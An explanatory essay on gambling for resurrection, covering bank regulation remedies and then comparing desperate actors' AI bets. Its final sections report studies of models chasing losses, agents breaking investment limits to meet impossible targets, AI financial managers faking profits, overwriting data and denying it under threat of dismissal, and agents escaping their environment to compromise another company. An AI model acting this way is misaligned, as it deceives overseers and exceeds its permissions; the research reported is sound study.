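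After Iguchi confessed in July 1995, Daiwa's managers hid his losses from American regulators for two months and filed a false report. The bank pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $340 million. It had also hidden earlier losses. In 1984 a subsidiary, Daiwa Trust, discovered that unauthorised bond trading had lost it $31 million. Its officers approved further trading in the hope of winning the money back, and by 1987 the loss had grown to $97 million. Head office instructed its American managers not to tell the regulators.

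## Remedies for banks and the evidence on them

A bank's owners prefer a bet when their equity plus the bank's franchise value is worth less than a threshold, which was 6.25 for the property venture. Regulators can give the owners more to lose, charge them for risk, limit the money they can stake or shorten the time they have to stake it. Most of these remedies can restrain a solvent bank, but once a bank is insolvent and about to close, several stop working and a few make the bet more attractive.

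### Capital requirements and franchise value

A capital requirement raises the owners' equity above the threshold. The extra equity also absorbs losses, so a better-capitalised bank would fail less often even if its managers behaved as before.

Because capital also cushions losses, a low failure rate does not prove that it made banks more careful. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) note in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* that banks in one country tend to face the same capital requirement, which leaves researchers with few comparisons. The case for capital as a cushion is stronger. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) conclude in *Bank Failures* that bad loans, low capital or falling earnings precede almost every failure, and that deposit insurance and emergency lending cannot prevent crises on their own.

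The rule's weakness is that it applies to reported capital. Since 1993 the average failed American bank has cost the deposit insurer 23 cents for every dollar of assets on its books, according to *Supervising Failing Banks*, by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner. Legal fees and poor sale prices explain part of this loss, but many of the assets were evidently worth much less than the banks had reported. Calomiris (2025) argues that regulators should use market values instead. That would be easier at large banks than at small ones, which often have no traded shares.

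Regulators can also protect franchise value by limiting competition, as the old ceilings on deposit rates did. Savers earn less as a result, and the protection lasts only until a competitor finds a way round the rule. It also doesn't discourage a bank that is about to close from gambling.

### Double and unlimited liability

Lawmakers can instead make owners pay in when a bank fails. Under double liability, a shareholder who had bought a share with a face value of $100 could lose that money and up to $100 more. If L is the extra amount the owners would owe after a failed bet, they prefer the bet when

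E + F + L < pU / (1 − p).

A penalty of 5 therefore deters a solvent bank as much as 5 of extra equity would. The result is different for the insolvent bank with assets of 95 and deposits of 100, which will close in a year unless it recovers.

| Owners' liability | Average result if the bank plays safe | Average result of the bet | Gain from betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Double, up to 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
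| Unlimited | −5 | −28 | −23 |

Under double liability, these owners owe the full 5 if they play safe, so the bet gives them a chance to escape the penalty as well as to profit. Only unlimited liability makes them bear the whole cost of the bet, provided they can pay.

The City of Glasgow Bank had unlimited liability, and it still hid its losses for years. *Desperate adventurers and men of straw*, a Bank of England article by Button, Knott and colleagues, reports that in June 1878 the bank claimed equity of about £1.5 million, or 13 per cent of its assets. When it closed that October, accountants found that its debts exceeded its assets by £5.2 million. Four borrowers accounted for three-quarters of its lending, and the bank had supported one of them since at least the mid-1860s.

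Some directors owed the bank large sums. Unlimited liability does little to deter people in that position, because they are judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm they cause. The ordinary shareholders paid instead. In November 1878 the liquidators demanded £500 a share, more than four times a teacher's annual earnings. Only a third of shareholders could pay in full, so the liquidators demanded another £2,250 a share the following April. That third covered almost three-quarters of the shortfall.

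Unlimited liability protected the depositors, who lost nothing, but public sympathy for the shareholders helped to end it. An 1879 law let banks cap the extra liability at a fixed multiple of each shareholder's investment, and the number of British banks with unlimited liability fell from 89 in 1869 to 2 in 1889. *The case for tiered liability*, a working paper on the failure, argues that lawmakers should have considered imposing heavier liability on insiders, who had information and power, than on outside shareholders.

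In the United States, double liability applied to all national banks and to state banks in most states until the 1930s. Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. They defined distress as a permanent or temporary closure, a takeover or an emergency share issue, and found it was 29 per cent more common where owners had ordinary limited liability. Shareholders owed the extra money only after a bank failed, so it could not have kept a bank open. The difference probably reflects how owners, managers or depositors behaved.

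Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, compared banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state banks did not, and reached a less favourable conclusion. Before the Depression, double liability made no significant difference to how much cash or capital banks held. During the Depression, banks with limited liability lost an extra 2.75 per cent of their deposits every six months compared with banks with double liability. The researchers infer that double liability made depositors feel safe, so depositors watched their banks less closely, which may have cancelled out the owners' extra caution.

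The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Aldunate and colleagues also found no sign that banks with limited liability had borrowed more or held less cash before the Depression. If double liability made banks safer, it probably did so by improving their loans or their response to early losses, neither of which is clearly visible in old balance sheets. Aldunate and colleagues interpret the larger withdrawals from limited-liability banks as a sign that those banks were in worse condition. The drawback that Anderson and colleagues identify would matter less today, because insured depositors already have little reason to watch their bank.

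Double liability also works less well in a nationwide crisis, because the authorities must collect from shareholders who are losing money elsewhere. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that double liability reduced risk but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. During the Depression, many of the shareholders who had to pay had played no part in running their banks, and the resentment this caused contributed to the repeal of double liability after 1933.

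### Deferred pay and clawback

Managers make most of the decisions at a large bank, so regulators may prefer to put the managers' money at risk. A bank can hold back part of their pay for several years, or claw back a bonus it has already paid.

The best evidence comes from marriage law in New England. In the 1860s and 1870s, bank presidents there owned large stakes in their banks and had double liability on them. A president could lose his wife's assets as well as his own unless he had married after his state passed a Married Women's Property Act. In a 2018 study summarised by the Cato Institute, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found that banks whose presidents were protected in this way borrowed more, renewed bad loans more often and lost more capital in the depression of 1873–78. The effect was stronger if the wife was rich. Local factories were equally likely to adopt steam power whichever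 kind of president ran the bank, so the caution of the unprotected presidents did not obviously hold back investment.

These presidents ran small banks without deposit insurance, and most of them were not facing closure. For a manager who is facing closure, a forfeit can make gambling more attractive, depending on its terms. The property venture was worth 0.28 to the manager of the insolvent bank, counting both the job and the shares. Suppose the bank is also holding back a bonus of 1, which the manager forfeits if the bank fails. Playing safe loses the bonus for certain, while the bet offers a 20 per cent chance of keeping it, so the bet's value to the manager rises to 0.48.

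Suppose instead that the manager forfeits the bonus in proportion to the insurer's loss, up to all of it at a loss of 40. The manager then forfeits 0.125 of the bonus by playing safe and an average of 0.8 by betting. Betting now leaves the manager about 0.4 worse off, so the manager refuses. Deferred pay can restrain even a desperate manager, but only if the manager still forfeits more when the loss is larger.

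### Risk-based insurance premiums

An insurer would remove the subsidy by charging the right price for risk. In the option example, the solvent bank's owners gained about 7.4 when it moved from bond-like to stock-like assets. They would have had no reason to switch if the bank's premium had immediately risen by the same amount.

American deposit insurance premiums did not vary with risk until 1993. From 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, because the law stopped the FDIC from charging highly rated, well-capitalised banks while its fund was above a target. Premiums now depend partly on reported capital and examiners' ratings, both of which tend to worsen only after a bank's loans have gone bad.

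Examiners rate American banks on the CAMELS scale, from 1 (the best) to 5. Verner and his co-authors found that failing banks had a rating of 1 or 2 in 52 per cent of observations from their last five years, and in 7 per cent from their last year. A deposit insurance premium based on these ratings would therefore often stay low while managers were making the loans that later caused the bank to fail.

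A higher premium also takes money from a bank that is already weak. If the insurer charges the insolvent bank 3, the bet is worth 3.4 to the owners instead of 4, but playing safe is worth nothing, so they still bet. Pricing can discourage a solvent bank from taking risks, but it cannot replace closing an insolvent one.

### Limits on growth and brokered deposits

Current law limits weak banks' access to some of the insured money that let weak American thrifts grow fast in the 1980s. A bank below the top capital category needs the FDIC's permission to accept brokered deposits and faces a cap on the interest it may offer. If its capital falls below the required minimum, it cannot accept brokered deposits at all, and the law restricts its growth.

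These limits stop a weak bank from raising the stakes, but not from betting what it already has. The insolvent bank could fund the property venture by selling some of its 95 in safe assets.

Limits that depend on low capital also tend to take effect late, because the losses from rapid growth have to appear first. In slides presented in 2026, Verner and his co-authors compared ways of predicting bank failure. Given one bank that will fail in four to five years and one that will not, a measure based on loan growth identifies the failing bank about 74 per cent of the time, and examiners' ratings do so about 66 per cent of the time. For failures within a year, the ratings are right 96 per cent of the time and loan growth 72 per cent. Rapid growth is therefore an early warning. A limit on fast growth at healthy-looking banks would act sooner, but it would also hold back many banks that were never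 going to fail.

### Making banks report their losses

Every remedy that depends on capital works better if banks admit their losses. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) studies software at Brazil's central bank that scans lenders' reports for early signs of trouble and alerts supervisors, who then raise the problem with the lender. Afterwards, lenders reported about 20 per cent more bad loans and set aside about 20 per cent more money for losses.

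These warnings did not force lenders to raise capital, and the central bank did not publish them. After a warning, lenders cut credit to borrowers with overdue payments by about 5 per cent relative to other borrowers, but did not reduce their lending overall. Other lenders in the same municipality also began reporting more problems, presumably because they thought they might be warned next. But supervisors did not choose the lenders at random. Most of those they warned were not close to failing, and owners with nothing left to lose might ignore a private warning.

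American examiners have a similar effect on failing banks. In its last year, a failing bank had a 30 per cent chance of revising its reported equity downwards in the quarter after an examination, compared with 3 per cent for banks that survived. Failing banks' equity fell by about 9 per cent of assets over their last five years, and Verner and his co-authors found that about 4 of those 9 percentage points came from revisions to reports the banks had already filed.

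### Prompt corrective action

Prompt corrective action limits a supervisor's freedom to delay intervening. Congress enacted it in 1991. That year, the GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. The law sorts banks into categories by several capital ratios, two of which appear below. A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops to a lower category.

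| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of total assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | Needs permission for brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | Must file a plan to restore capital; limits on growth, new branches and acquisitions |
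| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Limits on executive pay; regulator can order a share sale, a merger or new management |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2 or less | Regulator normally closes the bank within 90 days |

The rule in the last row matters most for gambling, because under it regulators must close a bank while it still has some equity. If the accounts are accurate, the owners lose something when the bank fails, and the insurer may lose nothing.

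Banks' accounts are often inaccurate. A bank with assets of 100 might report core capital of 6 while delaying the write-off of 7 in bad loans. It qualifies for the top row even though those losses would wipe out its owners' equity. When it records the losses, it may fall through several categories within a few months.

This is the main reason only about a quarter of the American banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 faced prompt corrective action first. Regulators may use the strongest measures only once a bank's legal capital is low enough, and Verner and his co-authors found that many banks became critically undercapitalised only just before they failed. Examiners often had to make a bank write down its assets before the law allowed them to act. The abstract of a later revision of their paper describes closures as decisions based on "hard information about book equity", which supervisors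 themselves help to produce.

Regulators also acted against many of the other failed banks. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks faced some public enforcement action, compared with about 35 per cent of survivors. The one-quarter figure counts published orders, so it leaves out restrictions that the law applies automatically without one.

The rule's first big test came after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. According to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, the GAO thought that capital levels lagged behind other signs of trouble and that the rule had done little to save banks or contain the cost of their failures. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the rule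 properly, but that its reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn had limited its effect.

A better trigger for intervention might help. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) recommends a ratio that compares a bank's capital and loss reserves with its bad loans. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, equity of 4, reserves of 1 and bad loans of 8. If the bad loans will lose half their value, the bank's real cushion is about 1. It would count as adequately capitalised under current rules but be due for closure under the new measure. Managers could still defeat the measure by renewing bad loans to make them look healthy.

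Cole and White estimated what delays in closing banks cost after 2007, which suggests how much an earlier trigger for closure could save. But their estimate is hypothetical, because it isn't based on cases where regulators acted faster.

### A test of stricter supervision

Supervisors are usually strictest with the weakest banks, so a simple comparison would make strict supervision appear to cause failures. Verner and his co-authors avoided this problem by using the schedule on which many healthy state-chartered banks alternate between state examiners and examiners from the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. Earlier research had found that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do.

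When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some banks had last been examined by the state and were due for a federal examination, while others had just had a federal examination and were due for a state one. The order was unrelated to the banks' condition, and the two groups had similar size, capital, bad loans and ratings before the crisis. Examiners soon had too much work and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so the early difference in how strictly the two groups were examined lasted for years.

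The table shows the estimated effect of a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman failed.

| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure by the end of 2013 | +3.2 points | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to the bank's | −432 days | 962 days |
| Insurer's loss, as a share of a failed bank's assets | −9.2 points | 22% |
| Chance of prompt corrective action | +1.1 points | 1.8% |
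| Dividends, as a share of 2008 assets | −1.4 points | 11% |
| Loan growth, 2008–2013 | −5.8 points | 14% |
| Loan growth, 2008–2018 | No significant effect | 49% |

Banks under stricter supervision admitted more losses, paid out less to shareholders and closed more than a year sooner. As the theory of debt overhang predicts, they did not issue more shares. The effect on failure was 4.3 percentage points at banks in areas where house prices had done worst and 2.1 percentage points elsewhere.

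The results on failure and lending come from more than 3,000 banks, but those on speed and cost come from only 116 failures, and the effect on cost is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Some of that saving may also have come from closing banks in better condition, and some from money that banks had kept instead of paying dividends.

Verner and his co-authors attribute about a third of the saving to faster closure, which would leave banks less time to gamble. They call this an upper limit because banks with larger losses tend to fail sooner. But that tendency would make the benefit of speed look smaller than it is, so the true share could be higher.

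The saving is also per failed bank, so the insurer's total bill may not have fallen. If stricter supervision raised the number of failures from 2 to 5 in every 100 banks of equal size and cut the insurer's loss on each from 28 to 19 per cent of assets, the total loss would rise from 56 to 95 per cent of one bank's assets. Whether strictness saved money overall depends on how many of the additional failed banks would otherwise have recovered, which the study does not estimate.

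The clearest drawback of stricter supervision was that banks lent less. Some of the lost loans would have gone to borrowers who could not repay, but business loans with fairly low default rates also fell, and the banks closed branches. Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago, who discussed the study at a conference, pointed out that it shows stricter supervision has an effect but doesn't show how strict supervisors should be. Tomy also doubted that ratings prove supervisors are well informed, since an examiner might give a 5 only when everyone can see that the bank will fail.

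The sample consists of banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and most of them got into trouble through bad loans. It provides little evidence about very large banks or about losses from rising interest rates, such as those at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Sale, resolution plans and bail-in

A supervisor is more likely to close a bank if the closure will cause little disruption, as is usually the case in the United States. Of the 557 commercial banks that have failed there since 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, which gives the FDIC a weekend to transfer the bank to a buyer. Other banks acquired more than 500 of them, usually with all the deposits. Customers keep their accounts, but shareholders generally lose their investment.

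This makes the threat of closure more believable, but it also reassures people, such as uninsured depositors, who might otherwise have monitored the bank. From 1992 to 2008, 43 per cent of failures caused losses to these depositors, compared with 6 per cent since then, according to Verner and his co-authors. An insurer that closes banks early in a crisis may also have to sell them for less, because fewer buyers may bid. The FDIC's auctions attracted two to three times as many bidders in 2012–14 as in 2009–11.

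The largest banks have few possible buyers, so regulators make them write resolution plans, often called living wills, which set out how the authorities could wind them up without a panic. Under a bail-in, the authorities cancel some of the bank's bonds or turn them into shares, so that bondholders rather than taxpayers cover the loss. Bondholders who expect this should charge a risky bank more interest, as the suspicious lenders did in Berg and Heider's example.

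Bail-in has worked at least once at a large bank. In June 2017 European authorities wiped out the shareholders and junior bondholders of Spain's Banco Popular and sold it overnight to Santander for €1, without public money. But governments may not follow their plans in a wider panic, and if creditors expect a rescue, they have little reason to charge for risk. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside their resolution plan and arranged a state-supported sale to UBS. They wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, while its shareholders still received something. The same month, American regulators protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those far above the insurance limit.

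### What American supervisors changed in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 American regulators have been narrowing what examiners look for. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed to reserve most formal criticism for practices likely to cause material financial harm and for breaches of the law. In November the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The Fed also made it easier for a large bank with one poor rating to count as well managed, and planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

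Other changes took effect in 2026. In January, the OCC stopped imposing examination requirements on small banks beyond those set by law. From April, the largest banks faced a looser limit on borrowing relative to their total assets. Regulators said the old limit had discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds. Critics replied that the change would let the banks' insured subsidiaries operate with less equity, which leaves their owners with less to lose.

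Supporters of the supervisory changes, including Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argue that examiners had let minor complaints distract them from serious dangers. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has criticised supervision for restricting credit. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, warned that the changes might force examiners to wait until a problem was too large to fix, because poor management usually shows up before the losses it causes.

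Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, yet it had recently held a satisfactory overall rating. Supporters of the changes can argue that its examiners focused on the wrong problems, while opponents can argue that the examiners found many problems but needed to act sooner and more forcefully.

The test of stricter supervision doesn't settle the argument. Its benefits came largely from making banks admit losses on loans, which are a material financial risk under any definition, so examiners could drop complaints about paperwork and keep those benefits. The staff cuts are harder to defend, because after 2008 overstretched examiners kept returning to the banks they had caught early, and the banks they had missed stayed open longer. Stricter supervision also reduced lending at first, which supports the reformers, but that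 effect had faded by 2018.

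## How gambling with AI resembles a failing bank's bet and how it differs

Financial gamblers for resurrection are close to ruin, can lose only a limited amount themselves, can stake what belongs to other people and can act before anyone stops them. The same can be true of people who stake their survival on an AI system they cannot trust. For example, a company near collapse might release a system it has not made safe. A manager hiding a problem might give it to an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself. A government losing a war might let an unreliable system control weapons.

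### Three actors and the four conditions

Suppose a software company has enough cash for six more weeks. It has built an AI agent that could win back its customers, but checking that the agent keeps to its instructions would take three months, and the company will close if it waits that long. Limited liability caps what the owners can lose by releasing the agent now. If the agent does 500 million of damage to customers' systems and the company has 5 million left, the victims can recover at most 5 million. The company can also publish software in an afternoon, long before a court or regulator could react.

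The software company differs from an insolvent bank mainly in what it stakes. The bank bets with its depositors' money. The company has already built its system, so it needs little extra money to release it, and most of what it puts at risk belongs to strangers who never lent it anything. Its investors have no deposit insurance, so they have more reason than depositors to watch what it does. But shareholders who are about to lose everything may also want the company to release the system.

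An engineering manager might have concealed for a year that a product fails its safety tests, with an audit due next month. If the manager gives an agent access to the company's records and tells it to get the product through, the manager is in the position of a rogue trader. The employer owns everything at stake, and the manager already expects dismissal, so a larger disaster would make little difference to the manager personally. An agent could also make the concealment easier. Klein had to keep up his fake trades by hand, and Leeson needed his staff's help, but an agent could do this work around the clock, with no clerk who might report it.

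A leader losing a war may expect to lose office, and perhaps liberty or life, so further damage to the country may leave the leader little worse off. Other people bear most of that damage. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that states competing for dangerous technologies endanger citizens of rival and neutral countries as well as their own. Criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the American government, and pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. The government also meets the fourth condition most easily, because nobody outside it has the authority to stop it.

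Most AI development does not fit this pattern. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Even if he is right about the danger, neither company was near collapse, and the same article describes their business as enormously lucrative. They are more like a solvent bank that takes too much risk than an insolvent one with nothing left to protect. A healthy company may still reason like a failing one if it believes that coming second would be as bad as going bankrupt.

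### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, an actor without an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of survival and a 95 per cent chance of ordinary defeat, such as bankruptcy or a lost war. Using the system raises the chance of survival to 30 per cent and lowers the chance of ordinary defeat to 50 per cent, but adds a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe for everyone.

Count survival as 1, ordinary defeat as 0 and catastrophe as C. Refusing is worth 0.05 and accepting is worth 0.30 + 0.20C, so the actor refuses when

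0.30 + 0.20C < 0.05,

or whenever C is below −1.25. At exactly −1.25, catastrophe is worse than ordinary defeat by one and a quarter times as much as survival is better than it.

| Value given to catastrophe | Refuse the system | Use the system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Use it |
| −1.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifferent |
| −10 | 0.05 | −1.70 | Refuse it |

The actor in the first row is like the owners of the insolvent bank, who did not care how much the insurer lost. But the bank's owners were indifferent because the law limited their liability, whatever they thought of the insurer. An AI catastrophe might also kill the person who caused it, so the value of C depends on how much worse that person thinks it is than ordinary defeat. A leader who expects to be executed after losing a war may put C close to 0, while the leader's citizens, most of whom would survive a defeat,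 would put it far lower.

Some officials talk as if defeat were the worst possible outcome. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this implies that C is 0, but a political remark is weak evidence of how a government would choose.

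### When a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway

Even an actor who dreads catastrophe may accept the bet if a rival is about to make the same one. Suppose the rival's system creates a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe whatever the actor does. Refusing is then worth 0.05 + 0.20C, and accepting is still worth 0.30 + 0.20C. Because the catastrophe term is the same in both, the actor accepts however bad the catastrophe would be.

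Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this result in a model of two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", both players deploy even though the expected result is negative. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because more deployments become harmful overall while the players wait no longer than before. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, makes a policy version of the argument and warns that a state might launch an unfinished and unsafe system just to stop its rival from deploying first.

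The result depends on the assumption that restraint doesn't change the danger. If refusing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, the actor in the example would refuse whenever C was below −2.5. Restraint could have that effect if two unsafe systems are more dangerous than one, or if the rival is racing only because it expects the actor to race. Tan acknowledges that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the danger is greater than the advantage of moving first. The players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes the rival is already speeding up.

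Other models of the race also differ on whether danger deters firms. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that competition leads firms to take excessive risks when advancing the technology endangers them all. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low risk of disaster lets firms race for ever and a high risk rules that out. These models show which assumptions lead to a reckless race, but not which assumptions hold for actual companies or governments.

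### Losses that nobody can cover or reverse

The insolvent bank's insurer could not lose more than the bank owed its depositors, and the depositors would still get their money back. The harm that a company's AI system might do is not limited by the company's debts or assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks from their policies, and no fund could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

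Closing a bank also stops its managers from making new bets, but closing an AI company would not recall copies of a model that others had already downloaded. It also might not stop an agent running on computers the company does not control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a more extreme possibility, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

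It usually makes sense to wait and learn more before making a risky, irreversible decision, but a desperate actor gains little by waiting. The software company with six weeks of cash would close before its three months of tests produced results.

The danger is also harder to measure with AI. A bank can hide its losses, but an examiner who revalues its loans can estimate how far it is from insolvency. The software company's accounts show when it will run out of cash, but there is no accounting rule for estimating the chance of catastrophe from an AI system's behaviour. An actor who wants to accept the bet can therefore choose an estimate low enough to justify it. If the actor in the example puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent instead of 20, with the chance of survival still 30 per cent, it will refuse the bet only if its C is below −12.5.

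Outsiders may not know how capable an AI company's systems are either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to limit their pace but can't see each other's internal systems until they are deployed. The longer a system stays internal, the bigger the lead a company can build by breaking the agreement before its rival responds. Hidden capabilities can therefore give even a healthy AI company time to gamble, as hidden insolvency does for a bank.

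A supervisor can close a bank, a court can stop a company and an employer can dismiss a manager. Legislators, generals or allies may restrain a government, but no outside authority can take it over and wind it up. In Downs and Rocke's model of war, citizens can at least remove the leader after a bad result, but after an AI catastrophe there might be no later election.

### Loss-chasing by language models

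A property loan carries the same risk however desperate the banker who made it. But when a person gambles on an AI agent, the agent takes further actions of its own, and its losses or the target it has to meet may lead it to gamble too.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on a simulated slot machine. The model started each game with $100 and could stop at any time. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the stake, so the model lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. The most extreme results came from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

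| Rule for setting the stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model chooses again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chooses again each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Neither letting the model choose its stake nor raising the limit made much difference, but bankruptcies jumped when the model could change its stake after each result. With a fixed stake it usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could revise the stake it played about 16 rounds. On a machine that loses money on average, longer play alone leads to more bankruptcies, so the 85 per cent reflects longer play as well as how steeply the model raised its bets.

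Some of the difference also comes from games in which the model never bet. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison, LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 6 per cent with fixed stakes to 82 per cent with variable ones, but it placed no bet in 44 of the 100 fixed-stake games. The rate for Gemma-2-9B, another small model, rose from 1 to 15 per cent. Three larger models also went bankrupt more often when they could vary their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum stake. Explicitly telling a model to maximise its expected value narrowed the gap.

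None of this is gambling for resurrection, because the model had no debts, no supervisor was about to close it, and it could have kept its remaining money by stopping. The closest human comparison is the Chicago traders who took more risk with their own money after a bad morning. Even the evidence for loss-chasing is mixed. When the models could vary their bets, the share of the balance they staked rose by an average of 58 per cent after a loss, but also by 28 per cent after a win.

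Other experiments on older models had similar results. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) offered four OpenAI models a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it. GPT-4.1 gambled most often, followed by GPT-4o and then GPT-4. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 played a slot machine for an average of 37 rounds when told it was poor and about one round when told it was rich. But Dubedy also told the model to take calculated risks when it was poor and to avoid unnecessary ones when it was rich, so it may simply have been following instructions.

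Newer models have looked more cautious, at least in poker. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 without changing the other players' chips. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering but raised less often when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini hardly changed. Rong and colleagues concluded that most of the models became more cautious when they had fewer chips.

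This is good evidence against the idea that language models always gamble when they run short. But the researchers had taken the chips away, and the models saw only the current state of the game, with no record of earlier losses, so the experiment could not test loss-chasing. And a player with 100 chips, like a weak but solvent bank, still has something to lose.

### Agents with targets they cannot meet

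The manager with a hidden problem might give an agent a target it can reach only by breaking a rule. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, created this situation by having eight models manage a simulated investment portfolio for 30 periods, with a limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. All eight kept to the limit for the first ten periods. The researchers then raised the target return above what any permitted trade could achieve. In the next ten periods, seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, broke the limit in 90 to 100 per cent of their trades, and the eighth, Gemini-2.5-Flash, did so in 20 per cent. When the target stayed the same, no model broke the limit.

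A model may exceed the limit even when the manager asks for nothing improper. In a separate test, all eight models refused when a user told them outright to exceed the limit. But when they had only a return target, two of them exceeded the limit more than 90 per cent of the time. Klein's fake trades also began with an instruction he thought he could not meet.

Models did not treat every rule this way. In a wage-setting task, the final cost target was below the legal minimum wage, and three of the eight models, including GPT-5.4, never paid less than the minimum. The portfolio figures also leave out periods when a model took no action, so they may understate restraint. The agents had no losses to recover and faced no threat, so the experiment shows the effect of an impossible target rather than of desperation.

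In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did add a threat, telling an AI financial manager that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses. They also told it that its work might not be fully monitored. It then had to report five years of results, two profitable and three loss-making. Four models from 2025 each did this five times. The models reported the profitable years correctly in all 20 runs, but they faked a profit in 7 runs for the first loss-making year, 10 for the second and 14 for the third. In nine runs, the model also overwrote the original data for the final year. Three of the four models later denied having changed anything, even when the researchers showed them evidence.

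This resembles Leeson's secret account more closely than the slot-machine results do, because the agent concealed a loss to avoid a penalty. However, the main comparison is between profitable and loss-making years, so it does not separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the losses. All these experiments are simulations, and none includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

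### Why desperate actors may still hold back

Most distressed American banks cut their risk, so a company or government in trouble may do the same. A failing AI company could sell itself to a competitor or lay off staff, and its managers may avoid a gamble to protect their reputations. Its lenders may also take control before it gambles, as they did at the most distressed firms in the hurricane study. But most of the cautious banks were still solvent and had supervisors. A company with six weeks of cash may be unable to save itself by shrinking, and a government losing a war has no supervisor.

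Alarming incidents may also make companies more careful. OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its agents escaped. This counts against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race because the prize for winning stays the same. But the pause was partial and OpenAI could afford it, so it is weak evidence of what a company near bankruptcy would do.

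Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave when they are losing a race. The 338 participants played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, "Unsafe" development paid more than "Safe" and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. The winner got a large prize but might then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

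Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. But the researchers had not predicted this, and the effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of their analysis and not significant in another. Both predictions they had registered in advance failed. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor a player's general attitude to risk made a significant difference. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

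Players who were behind also had a simpler reason to choose Unsafe. Under the rules, only a player who won or tied could lose everything, so someone certain to finish second could collect the higher pay at no risk. Limited liability puts a bank's owners in a similar position, but an AI catastrophe would also harm whoever came second.

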